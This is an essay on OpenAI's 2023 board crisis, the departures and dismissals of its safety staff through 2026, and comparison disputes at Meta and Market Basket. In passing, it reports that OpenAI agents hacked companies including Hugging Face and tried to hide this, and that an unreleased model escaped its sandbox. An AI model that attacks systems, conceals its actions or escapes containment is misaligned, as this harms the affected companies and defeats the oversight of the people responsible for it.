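Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single event, led to the dismissal. She described problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. For example, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, the Daily Journal reported her as saying. McCauley said the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Such doubts are particularly serious for part-time directors, who depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company.

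McCauley was more specific in her deposition. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces a passage in which lawyers asked her about six incidents and she confirmed that each had contributed.

- The board had failed to add an AI safety expert, and Altman had dragged his feet over it.
- Altman had told directors that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
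- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed, falsely by her account, that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
- He had claimed, also falsely by her account, that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model.

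Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise, which supports the view that the directors acted partly out of caution. But the complaint in most of them is that Altman misled people or left them uninformed. Murati, who was closer to the daily work, said that her own concerns were "completely management related". The dismissal was therefore not simply a safety decision that commercially minded employees overturned.

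The employees could not consider these incidents because the directors did not publish them. For several days, the staff had only one sentence about candour to weigh against the visible damage. Altman's side was talking to them during this time, and McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

The board could not show that it had followed a careful procedure either. Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Nadella told the court that the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear account of the alleged lack of candour. Sutskever still thought dismissing Altman had been justified, but he said the board had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. He had not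 expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Murati might have made the board's case more believable, and Toner clearly thought so. Toner complained that Murati had shown no interest in telling her own team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's account, reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), is that she had serious complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. On that account, she had given the board evidence of bad management without asking it to dismiss anyone.

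Both accounts may be accurate. The directors relied on information from an executive whose support they had not secured, and then made her the public face of their decision. When she turned against it, they had no senior manager left who could explain it to the staff.

### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees probably felt personal loyalty to Altman. Hundreds posted hearts online in support of his return, and dozens posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people. But Sutskever and Murati signed the letter asking for his return despite deeply distrusting him. Sutskever had accused him of lying only weeks earlier, and Murati testified that he had at times deceived her and others.

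Murati and Sutskever both explained this as an effort to save the company. Murati thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever told the court that he had put his life into the company and did not want anyone to destroy it. These are later explanations by people who had good reason to play down other motives, but they fit what each was doing at the time. On Monday Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company.

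Fear of collapse also helps explain how the number of signatures could rise so fast. The main danger to OpenAI that Monday was that its employees would leave, so each new signature increased the danger and gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. Employees who didn't want to work for Microsoft might still have signed, hoping the board would give way and nobody would have to go. The board would have overestimated the walkout if it had counted them as certain departures, but it would have been just as wrong to ignore them, because they might well have followed if most of their colleagues had left.

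It is hard to tell how much peer pressure contributed to the number of signatures. Murati had signed, as had Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, so many employees would have noticed their own managers on the list. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter went from about 500 names to 747 in a day. Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join once enough others have, would predict such a rise, but it would also happen if a few hundred people simply got round to signing later.

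The sums behind the previous section's superstakeholder argument were very large. While Microsoft was discussing whether to take on OpenAI's staff, Lightcap texted that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Split equally among some 770 people, $25 billion would be more than $30 million each, although actual holdings must have been very unequal.

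Still, Sutskever does not fit that argument well. He voted to dismiss Altman even though he had about $4 billion in vested shares, probably more than any other individual, and he has said that he was not worried about losing them during the crisis. Perhaps he did not see the financial danger until the staff reacted. Equity plausibly motivated many signatories, but without a record of when each employee signed and what they owned, this has not been proven for any of them.

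The board's silence probably mattered more than any one of these motives, because it kept employees from learning the main reason not to sign. An employee who loved the company, owned a lot of its stock and wanted to keep in step with colleagues might still have hesitated after reading 52 pages of allegations about the chief executive. Some would have signed anyway, as Murati did despite knowing much of the material.

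### How much of the result was due to the letter

Journalists, including Goldman (2024) in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, have often credited the staff's threat with Altman's return. The order of events gives this some support. From Friday to Sunday, before the staff letter, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and OpenAI's executives pressed the directors, and the board responded by hiring Shear. Two days after the letter, the board took Altman back.

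Microsoft's job offer came only hours before the letter, so no stage of the crisis shows what either would have achieved without the other. The offer meant that employees could leave together and keep working with Altman, and the signatures showed the directors how many might accept. If only 50 people had shown interest in the jobs, the board could perhaps have rebuilt the company under Shear. The directors might also have expected many of the 747 people who threatened to leave to reconsider if they had had nowhere to go as a group.

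Investors were still trying to restore Altman on Monday, after the staff had acted, and Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to operate. The employees got the outcome they most wanted, but other people negotiated the details, with input from Microsoft. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions.

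Sutskever's testimony is the most direct evidence that fear of a walkout swayed a director. He said that if he had not changed sides, the company "would be destroyed". But he had signed the staff letter by early Monday morning, so he was reacting to the departures he expected, not to the final count. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out longer, even after they had seen nearly all the signatures, and may have given way for different reasons.

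Nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left. Lightcap's estimate suggests that Microsoft would have had to pay an enormous sum to compensate them fully for their OpenAI shares, and some employees might have been unwilling to join a much larger company on worse terms. The directors could have learned the number only by refusing the staff's demands, and they could have lost most of the company's employees by doing so.

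## Case record: departures of safety staff since 2024

Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. His departure and that of his colleague Jan Leike the same month became the best known in a series that continued into the autumn of 2026. None of the people who left is known to have set a deadline or told OpenAI in advance that they would stay if it met a particular demand, though some may have done so privately. The table shows the closest thing to a demand in each of the main cases, including one from Anthropic.

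| Who left | Nearest thing to a demand | When they made it | Who joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Nothing specific; he had lost trust in the leadership | After leaving | Nobody; others left separately |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | More computing power for safety research | His team asked internally; he complained publicly after resigning | His team, in the internal requests |
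| Rosie Campbell, after her team closed in late 2024 | Nothing specific; she wanted to keep working on the risks of AGI | After OpenAI had decided to close her team | Nobody |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Nothing specific; he called the race between companies irresponsible | On the day he resigned | Two colleagues, who agreed publicly but stayed |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | A more careful culture across the industry | In an essay about leaving | Nobody |
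| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, 2026 | Outside auditors, models that people can monitor, and open debate | A week after OpenAI fired them | Each other |

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023. The team was to work out how people could control an AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

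*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people who knew its work. The team had an ordinary budget that managers reviewed every quarter, and it could ask for extra capacity in between, but senior managers routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among the executives involved in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, relaying a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

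OpenAI had publicly committed computing power to the team, which ought to be one of the easier safety commitments to check, but one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, even the share the New Yorker reported would have given the team no grounds for complaint until 2026, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

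Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said the team had been short of it from the beginning. Several said Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and he played no part in the team's work after November 2023. If they are right, the safety researchers lost their most effective advocate because of the board crisis, months before anyone on the team resigned in protest.

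Leike posted "I resigned" on Tuesday, May 14, 2024, straight after the news of Sutskever's departure, Fortune (2024) reported. On Friday he gave his reasons, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in its search for computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of AI, according to The Decoder, but he had already resigned, so the company could no longer keep him by agreeing.

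OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It said it was integrating their work more deeply with its research teams and that the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). But a contributor to the legal site Lawfare said the team had dissolved almost as soon as its leaders left, and thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

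The order of events matters for judging Leike's leverage. If OpenAI had started to break up the team weeks before he resigned, he may have already lost it by the time he left. If it acted only after he resigned, his exit gave managers a convenient moment to close a unit whose requests they had been turning down for months. Neither order suggests that managers feared losing him. They also kept most of the team's researchers, at least at first, so the company lost less than it appeared to from the headlines.

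Altman and Brockman answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, said OpenAI had to keep raising the standard of its safety work, and described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about controlling future ones. People who care about safety can disagree about which approach is better, but that disagreement does not explain why OpenAI promised the computing power and then withheld it.

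### A slow exodus

Kahn counted at least six other AI safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the months before Leike and Sutskever did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophe from future AI systems, and that only about 16 remained by August. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was among those who had left.

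This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of a specialist group, but those 14 people were less than 2 percent of the about 770 people it employed in November 2023. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Managers therefore never had to consider losing all 14 at once.

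A joint threat by safety staff to leave might have influenced OpenAI somewhat. Goldman notes that AGI safety researchers produced some of the most effective methods for stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons, and OpenAI needs such methods to sell chatbots. But it could keep using them after their inventors left. It would have lost only what those people would have invented next, which is harder to value and easier to put off worrying about.

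Kokotajlo had thought about leaving before the board dismissed Altman, and said that the removal of safety-minded directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a chilling effect on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. His only regret about resigning was that he hadn't done it sooner, and someone who feels that way has little interest in bargaining over terms for staying.

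A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing safe systems and that rigorous debate about AI risk was crucial. Kokotajlo confirmed part of the company's case. He had friends still working on AGI safety there, and he said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. Other staff worked on the safety of current models. In August, a few months after setting up a safety and security committee, OpenAI gave a board seat to Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security. Several prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that AGI was decades away and that the worry about it was overblown. Managers who agreed with them would have seen the departures as a loss of talent, but not as a warning.

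### The AGI Readiness team

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that he had been leading a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. Brundage said that he had already given executives and the board a lot of advice about what the company needed to do, so he had spent years trying to influence OpenAI from the inside before he left.

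Rosie Campbell worked on that team. In May 2026 she told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. The team had worried particularly about a small number of companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI's capabilities. She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve the team. The company let members look for other positions, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

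The Mendocino Voice, summarising Campbell's testimony, reported that OpenAI told her at the same time that it would disband Superalignment. That date must be wrong, because Axios reported on May 17, 2024 that the team no longer existed, and Kahn described its closure four days later. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have merged two closures that she described separately. The later date fits the closure of AGI Readiness, whose leader left in October.

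Campbell could not have used her resignation as a threat, because OpenAI had already decided that it could do without her team. She thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether she understood how much computing power AI development required. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. The two sides had very different views of what OpenAI needed, and an employer that judges its needs by what its products require will see little danger in losing people who study the concentration of power.

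### The exit agreements

Safety staff and their allies won one clear point in 2024, over departing employees' equity. Employees who left OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement that strictly banned them from disparaging the company. As Kahn described the terms, those who refused to sign would lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Those who signed could lose it if they later criticised OpenAI in public or even acknowledged that the ban existed. For many employees, these shares were worth far more than their salaries. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity.

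The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing its paperwork. He invited former employees worried about an agreement they had signed to contact him to have it fixed.

Altman's reply was only a promise, but he made it quickly and publicly, and he extended it to people who had already left. OpenAI might have changed the terms anyway, since he said that work on them was under way. But if he really did not know about the clause, he cannot have ordered the change before someone told him about it. The publicity almost certainly sped up the change.

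OpenAI gave up very little by conceding. Altman said the company had never used the power he was giving up, and he did not have to delay a product or move computing power to another team. Outsiders could also check whether the clause was gone, but not whether OpenAI had addressed Leike's complaint about safety culture.

The other advantage was that the clause threatened all staff. An engineer who had no interest in AGI safety and had signed the letter for Altman in 2023 might still own a lot of OpenAI stock and expect to leave one day. Recruits would have reason to doubt the value of shares that the company could take back. OpenAI risked angering the same people whose threat had brought Altman back, even if none of them organised. This is an inference from their interests, since no one has published evidence of what Altman feared, but it would explain why he gave way on exit terms within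 days when his managers had refused requests for computing power for months.

The episode is therefore little evidence of how much power resignations have, because journalists applied the pressure and employees who still worked at OpenAI reinforced it. The concession still helped safety staff. Researchers can criticise a former employer more openly when they won't lose millions of dollars for it, and those who have left since have done so freely.

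### Incidents and petitions in 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems group for two years, left during another reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The company named an interim successor to Heidecke and began looking for a permanent one, so the safety work continued. The reorganisation does not prove that Heidecke left in protest, and he may have had ordinary reasons to go.

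That summer, AI agents built by OpenAI, which carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into several companies and tried to hide what they had done. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, a software company. Afterwards, employees across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. Of the 1,171 signatories, 394 were from OpenAI, where Wang had coined the term "pacing".

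More than half as many OpenAI employees signed this statement as had signed the letter for Altman, but this time they made no demand of OpenAI and did not threaten to leave. They explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a reason to take the request to a government that could bind every company at once. Taking it to a government also made signing safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, which an executive would hardly have done if signing had meant telling his employer to stop work.

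In August OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it did so because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. This was a far more expensive precaution than anything OpenAI did after the resignations of 2024. The July statement may have helped by showing managers how many of their own staff were worried. But the accident gave managers a reason of their own to stop, since an escaped model is a problem for the business too.

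### The Coxon resignation

Of the individual departures, Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic has the strongest claim to have influenced a company, though he was not on its safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in posts that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The count reached 169 million within days, 28 times the audience for Leike's resignation, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

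The response was unusually fast. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. On September 12 Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that he was matching a pledge by Anthropic.

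Coxon deserves some of the credit for this, though how much is unclear. The Hugging Face attack, which had helped persuade him to resign, was also alarming lawmakers and executives directly, so some of these steps might have followed without him. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had more reason than usual to look responsible. Once Anthropic had made the same promise, OpenAI could also concede with no risk of giving that rival an advantage.

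His case shows that a completed departure can matter a great deal when the public is already frightened. Anthropic had nothing to gain by negotiating with him. The pressure came from voters, legislators and future investors, and a researcher whose resignation attracted less attention could not count on their support.

### One more resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, then finding and fixing its problems, would fail once AI agents could act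 on their own. He wanted AI laboratories to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with backup systems to catch human mistakes. OpenAI answered that it was continually strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson resigned even though OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training, cancelled its latest model because of safety problems in testing, and warned more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he said that the culture at OpenAI was broken, and he argued in his essay that particular rules and new laws would not be enough. He may well be right, but no single decision by a chief executive could have satisfied him.

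A few days earlier OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR examined the attack independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information.

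The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang had opened an email meant for an executive whose inbox she could see. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).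 OpenAI has not published the details, and the three have an interest in their own version, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni made three recommendations to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise about outside auditors, to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and to stop making its models harder to monitor. The last concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had been investigating why this method worked less well on OpenAI's newest models. The piece ends with a line that employees posted in support of Altman in 2023, that OpenAI is nothing without its people.

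An unnamed research leader replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The authors therefore got agreement in principle, though the company said it had never abandoned these commitments. The authors also reported that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee who cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed will want more colleagues beside them before joining a protest. OpenAI could remove three people in a week, but the board could not have fired the 747 who threatened to leave in November 2023 without destroying the company.

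OpenAI took its first formal step on outside auditors on November 16, when it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workspace on its premises, discussions with employees, a dispute procedure and rules on when the assessors may publish. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears to give much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and observed that nobody had forced OpenAI to hire them. But he judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment, and noticed that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House, without mentioning what Altman had said in September.

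## Comparison cases: who left, how many, and what they wanted

The staff threat of November 2023 and the later safety departures differed in size, demand, target and timing, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Other disputes differ in only some of these ways, so including them helps to separate the effect of each difference.

### Seven researchers and a promise of better pay

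In June 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers away from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* names seven. Four had worked on important models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and o3, and the other three had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. Altman and OpenAI insiders said some of Meta's offers exceeded $100 million. Meta's technology chief said that only a small group of senior recruits had received offers that large, and that these were complex packages rather than cash bonuses.

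Within days Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he, Altman and other leaders were working around the clock to talk to employees with offers, and that the company was "recalibrating comp" (revising pay).

Those seven people are half the number that Daniel Kokotajlo estimated had left OpenAI's work on AGI safety by August 2024, yet managers reacted far faster. The number of departures therefore can't explain why the safety staff achieved so little. Chen was mainly responding to the employees who were still considering Meta's offers. The earlier departures had shown him that Meta would pay and that researchers would accept, which raised the chance that others would follow. One executive also complained of "ridiculous exploding offers", which expire quickly and so give the employer a deadline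 even if the employee threatens nothing.

OpenAI could respond by offering selected people any amount of money. But Chen wrote in a memo that he would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others". The memo was a promise, and it does not show what OpenAI later paid.

Chen also wrote that the company had become too focused on product releases and should return to its "main quest" of building AGI. A year earlier, Jan Leike had complained that the company prioritized products, but he wanted more preparation for the dangers of AGI. None of the seven is known to have asked for a change of policy, so the episode can't show whether researchers this valuable could have gotten one.

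### Market Basket in 2014

Employees of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, also won back a dismissed chief executive, though most of them lacked the rare skills and plentiful job offers that OpenAI's researchers had. The chain had 71 stores and 25,000 employees in 2014, according to OnLabor, a blog about labour law. Full-time clerks started at $12 an hour.

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company. In June 2014 one relative switched sides, and the new majority used its control of the board to fire Arthur T. Demoulas, the chief executive. The directors said they fired him because he had failed to give them information or meet with them when they asked, according to a judge's ruling in a later dispute (Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*). This persuaded few employees, as did a similar complaint that OpenAI's directors later made about Altman.

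Market Basket's workers feared that the new leaders would sell the chain or cut wages and benefits. Besides regular bonuses, the company paid the equivalent of 15 percent of each employee's wages into a retirement plan, and some longtime workers retired with more than $1 million. The workers had a large financial interest in keeping the business as it was, although they held nothing comparable to shares in a startup.

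On July 15 hundreds of employees surrounded the headquarters. The two new chief executives threatened to fire anyone who stayed away from work, then fired eight managers who had led the protests. About 5,000 people came to the next rally. Drivers and warehouse workers did much of the early damage. By the afternoon of July 18 only three of the 75 deliveries scheduled for that day had reached the stores.

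As the fresh food ran out, customers began to boycott the chain, and some taped receipts from its competitors to the windows. Many suppliers refused to fill orders. By one estimate, sales fell 95 percent, and the company was losing up to $10 million a day. OnLabor reports that the stores stayed open throughout, but a director later testified that all of them eventually closed. Laster found that the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

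The family reached a deal on August 27, nine weeks after the dismissal and about six weeks after the protests began. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped broker it. Demoulas returned, and so did the managers who had lost their jobs.

Workers without scarce skills can still have leverage if enough of them stop work together. A supermarket can easily replace one cashier, but not thousands of employees in the same week, and losing a few dozen drivers can empty the shelves. The workers were on strike, so they could return the day Demoulas did. Because they had already walked out, the owners did not have to guess whether they would carry out a threat.

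However, Demoulas returned through a deal in which he and his three sisters bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion. OnLabor reports that the investment firm Blackstone contributed $550 million. The walkout made the cousins willing to sell, but the workers got what they wanted because someone on their side could raise the money for the purchase. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shares to buy, but its staff had a similarly rich ally in Microsoft, an advantage that the safety researchers who left later lacked.

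The protest also had help from senior management. Demoulas denied any part in it, but Laster did not believe him. Before his dismissal, Demoulas had asked his chief lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Altman likewise discussed with Mira Murati when to send the staff's letter to the board. A dismissed chief executive has a strong personal reason to organise a revolt and knows the people who could run it. No single employee gains nearly as much when a company becomes more careful.

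### Market Basket's second dismissal

The board removed Demoulas again in 2025, and this time he did not come back. He had fallen out with his sisters, who together owned about 60 percent of the company to his 28 percent, and they had brought in three independent directors. In August 2024 those directors gave him a written list of problems to fix, including budgeting, the board's access to managers and plans for his succession, but he made little progress on any of them.

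In January 2025 two of the directors asked a recently retired executive whether removing Demoulas would set off another walkout. He doubted it. But in April two people told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The directors also learned that Demoulas had paid employees a $15 million bonus to thank them for 2014 without telling the board.

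Before they acted against Demoulas, the three directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that left out a fellow director whom they expected to warn him. In late May they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his lieutenants and his children who worked at the company. Other executives ran the stores while a law firm investigated. The directors fired him on September 9, after mediation failed.

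His supporters tried to repeat 2014. They ran a social media campaign, and two of the suspended lieutenants went to more than 25 company sites to rally employees. An article in the Boston Globe called for a boycott. But eight weeks after the suspensions, GBH News (2025) reported that even two fired executives would not call for one and said it was a personal choice. In December, The Salem News (2025) described 22 busy checkout lines at one of the largest stores. Laster upheld the dismissal in April 2026 and wrote that the company was performing well.

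The company had more stores and more employees than in 2014, so a walkout could have done at least as much damage. Tom Kochan, an MIT professor who had written a case study of the first dispute, predicted in June 2025 that there would be no second uprising. He told Boston Globe columnist Leung that a quarrel over succession was too abstract to move customers or ordinary workers. Grocery prices had also risen a great deal, which made it harder for shoppers to give up a cheap store.

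The board's preparations may also have mattered. Suspending the lieutenants removed the people most likely to start a walkout, much as removing one person stops the riot in Granovetter's threshold model. The directors also hadn't given workers a new boss to resent. The company brought in two chief executives at once in 2014, but in June 2025 the post was still empty, according to The Boston Globe's *What’s happening inside Market Basket?*. The majority owners supported the directors, so Demoulas had no obvious way to buy his job back. The evidence can't separate these explanations, though the retired executive's doubts suggest support for a walkout was weak even before the board acted.

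OpenAI's directors had done almost none of this groundwork in 2023. Even if they had, it might not have been enough, because most of Altman's senior managers and the company's largest investor wanted him back.

Goodwin's *There’s Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, stresses that directors need not fully investigate every rumour before they protect a company from a walkout. A threat to leave can therefore backfire, because a board that hears of it early may remove the organisers before they have gathered support.

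### One resignation over the Pentagon agreement

Safety researchers might have little influence because managers see their work as optional. If so, someone from another part of OpenAI who resigned on principle should have had more influence. Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation in March 2026 is a rough test of this.

On February 27 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the US Department of Defense's classified networks. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had collapsed hours earlier because Anthropic insisted on limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski announced her resignation on March 7.

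Many reports overstated her seniority. *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News, called her head of robotics and consumer hardware. OpenAI replied that other people led both divisions. It said she had been responsible for hardware and operations within robotics and was not a researcher, according to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she led work on augmented-reality glasses. She was thus a senior manager on the product side and not a member of the safety staff.

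Kalinowski objected mainly to how OpenAI had reached its decision. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said she was acting on principle and had deep respect for Altman. OpenAI answered that the agreement was "a workable path" with clear limits, and that it would keep discussing the subject with employees and others (Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026)). It offered her nothing new, but she had not asked for anything, and it was too late for OpenAI to deliberate longer before signing.

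OpenAI tightened the agreement before Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation did not prompt the change. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the new terms in an update of March 2, five days before she resigned. They forbid the intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, implies the opposite order by mentioning a senior employee's resignation and then saying that Altman "later" apologised and promised to renegotiate.

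Customers were probably part of the reason OpenAI decided to amend its Defense Department deal. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day and that Anthropic's app, Claude, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The percentage does not show how many people left, but OpenAI could see which competitor they were moving to. Employees had objected too, and Kalinowski may have been among them before she resigned. By March 3 Altman was calling the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

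The concession may have been easy to make. OpenAI said the department had shared its position on surveillance throughout. If so, the new wording recorded what both sides already accepted. As RANE (2026) pointed out, Altman announced no change on lethal autonomous weapons, although they were one of the two subjects in Kalinowski's statement. He also told employees at a March 3 meeting that they did not "get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were right, according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

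In the autumn, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the hire as part of a trend of putting more resources into defence projects.

Kalinowski's work was closer to OpenAI's products than the safety researchers' work was, but her resignation did no more than theirs to change the company's course. Like most of the safety staff who left, she resigned alone, after the decision had been made, and without making a demand. The way they left is a plausible reason their resignations had so little effect, although OpenAI may also have found a hardware manager easy to replace.

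### Project Maven, a protest for restraint

Every success described so far involved a chief executive's job or employees' pay. But in 2018 Google's staff got the company to give up military work that it expected to be profitable. That makes theirs the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks employees' power only protects the business.

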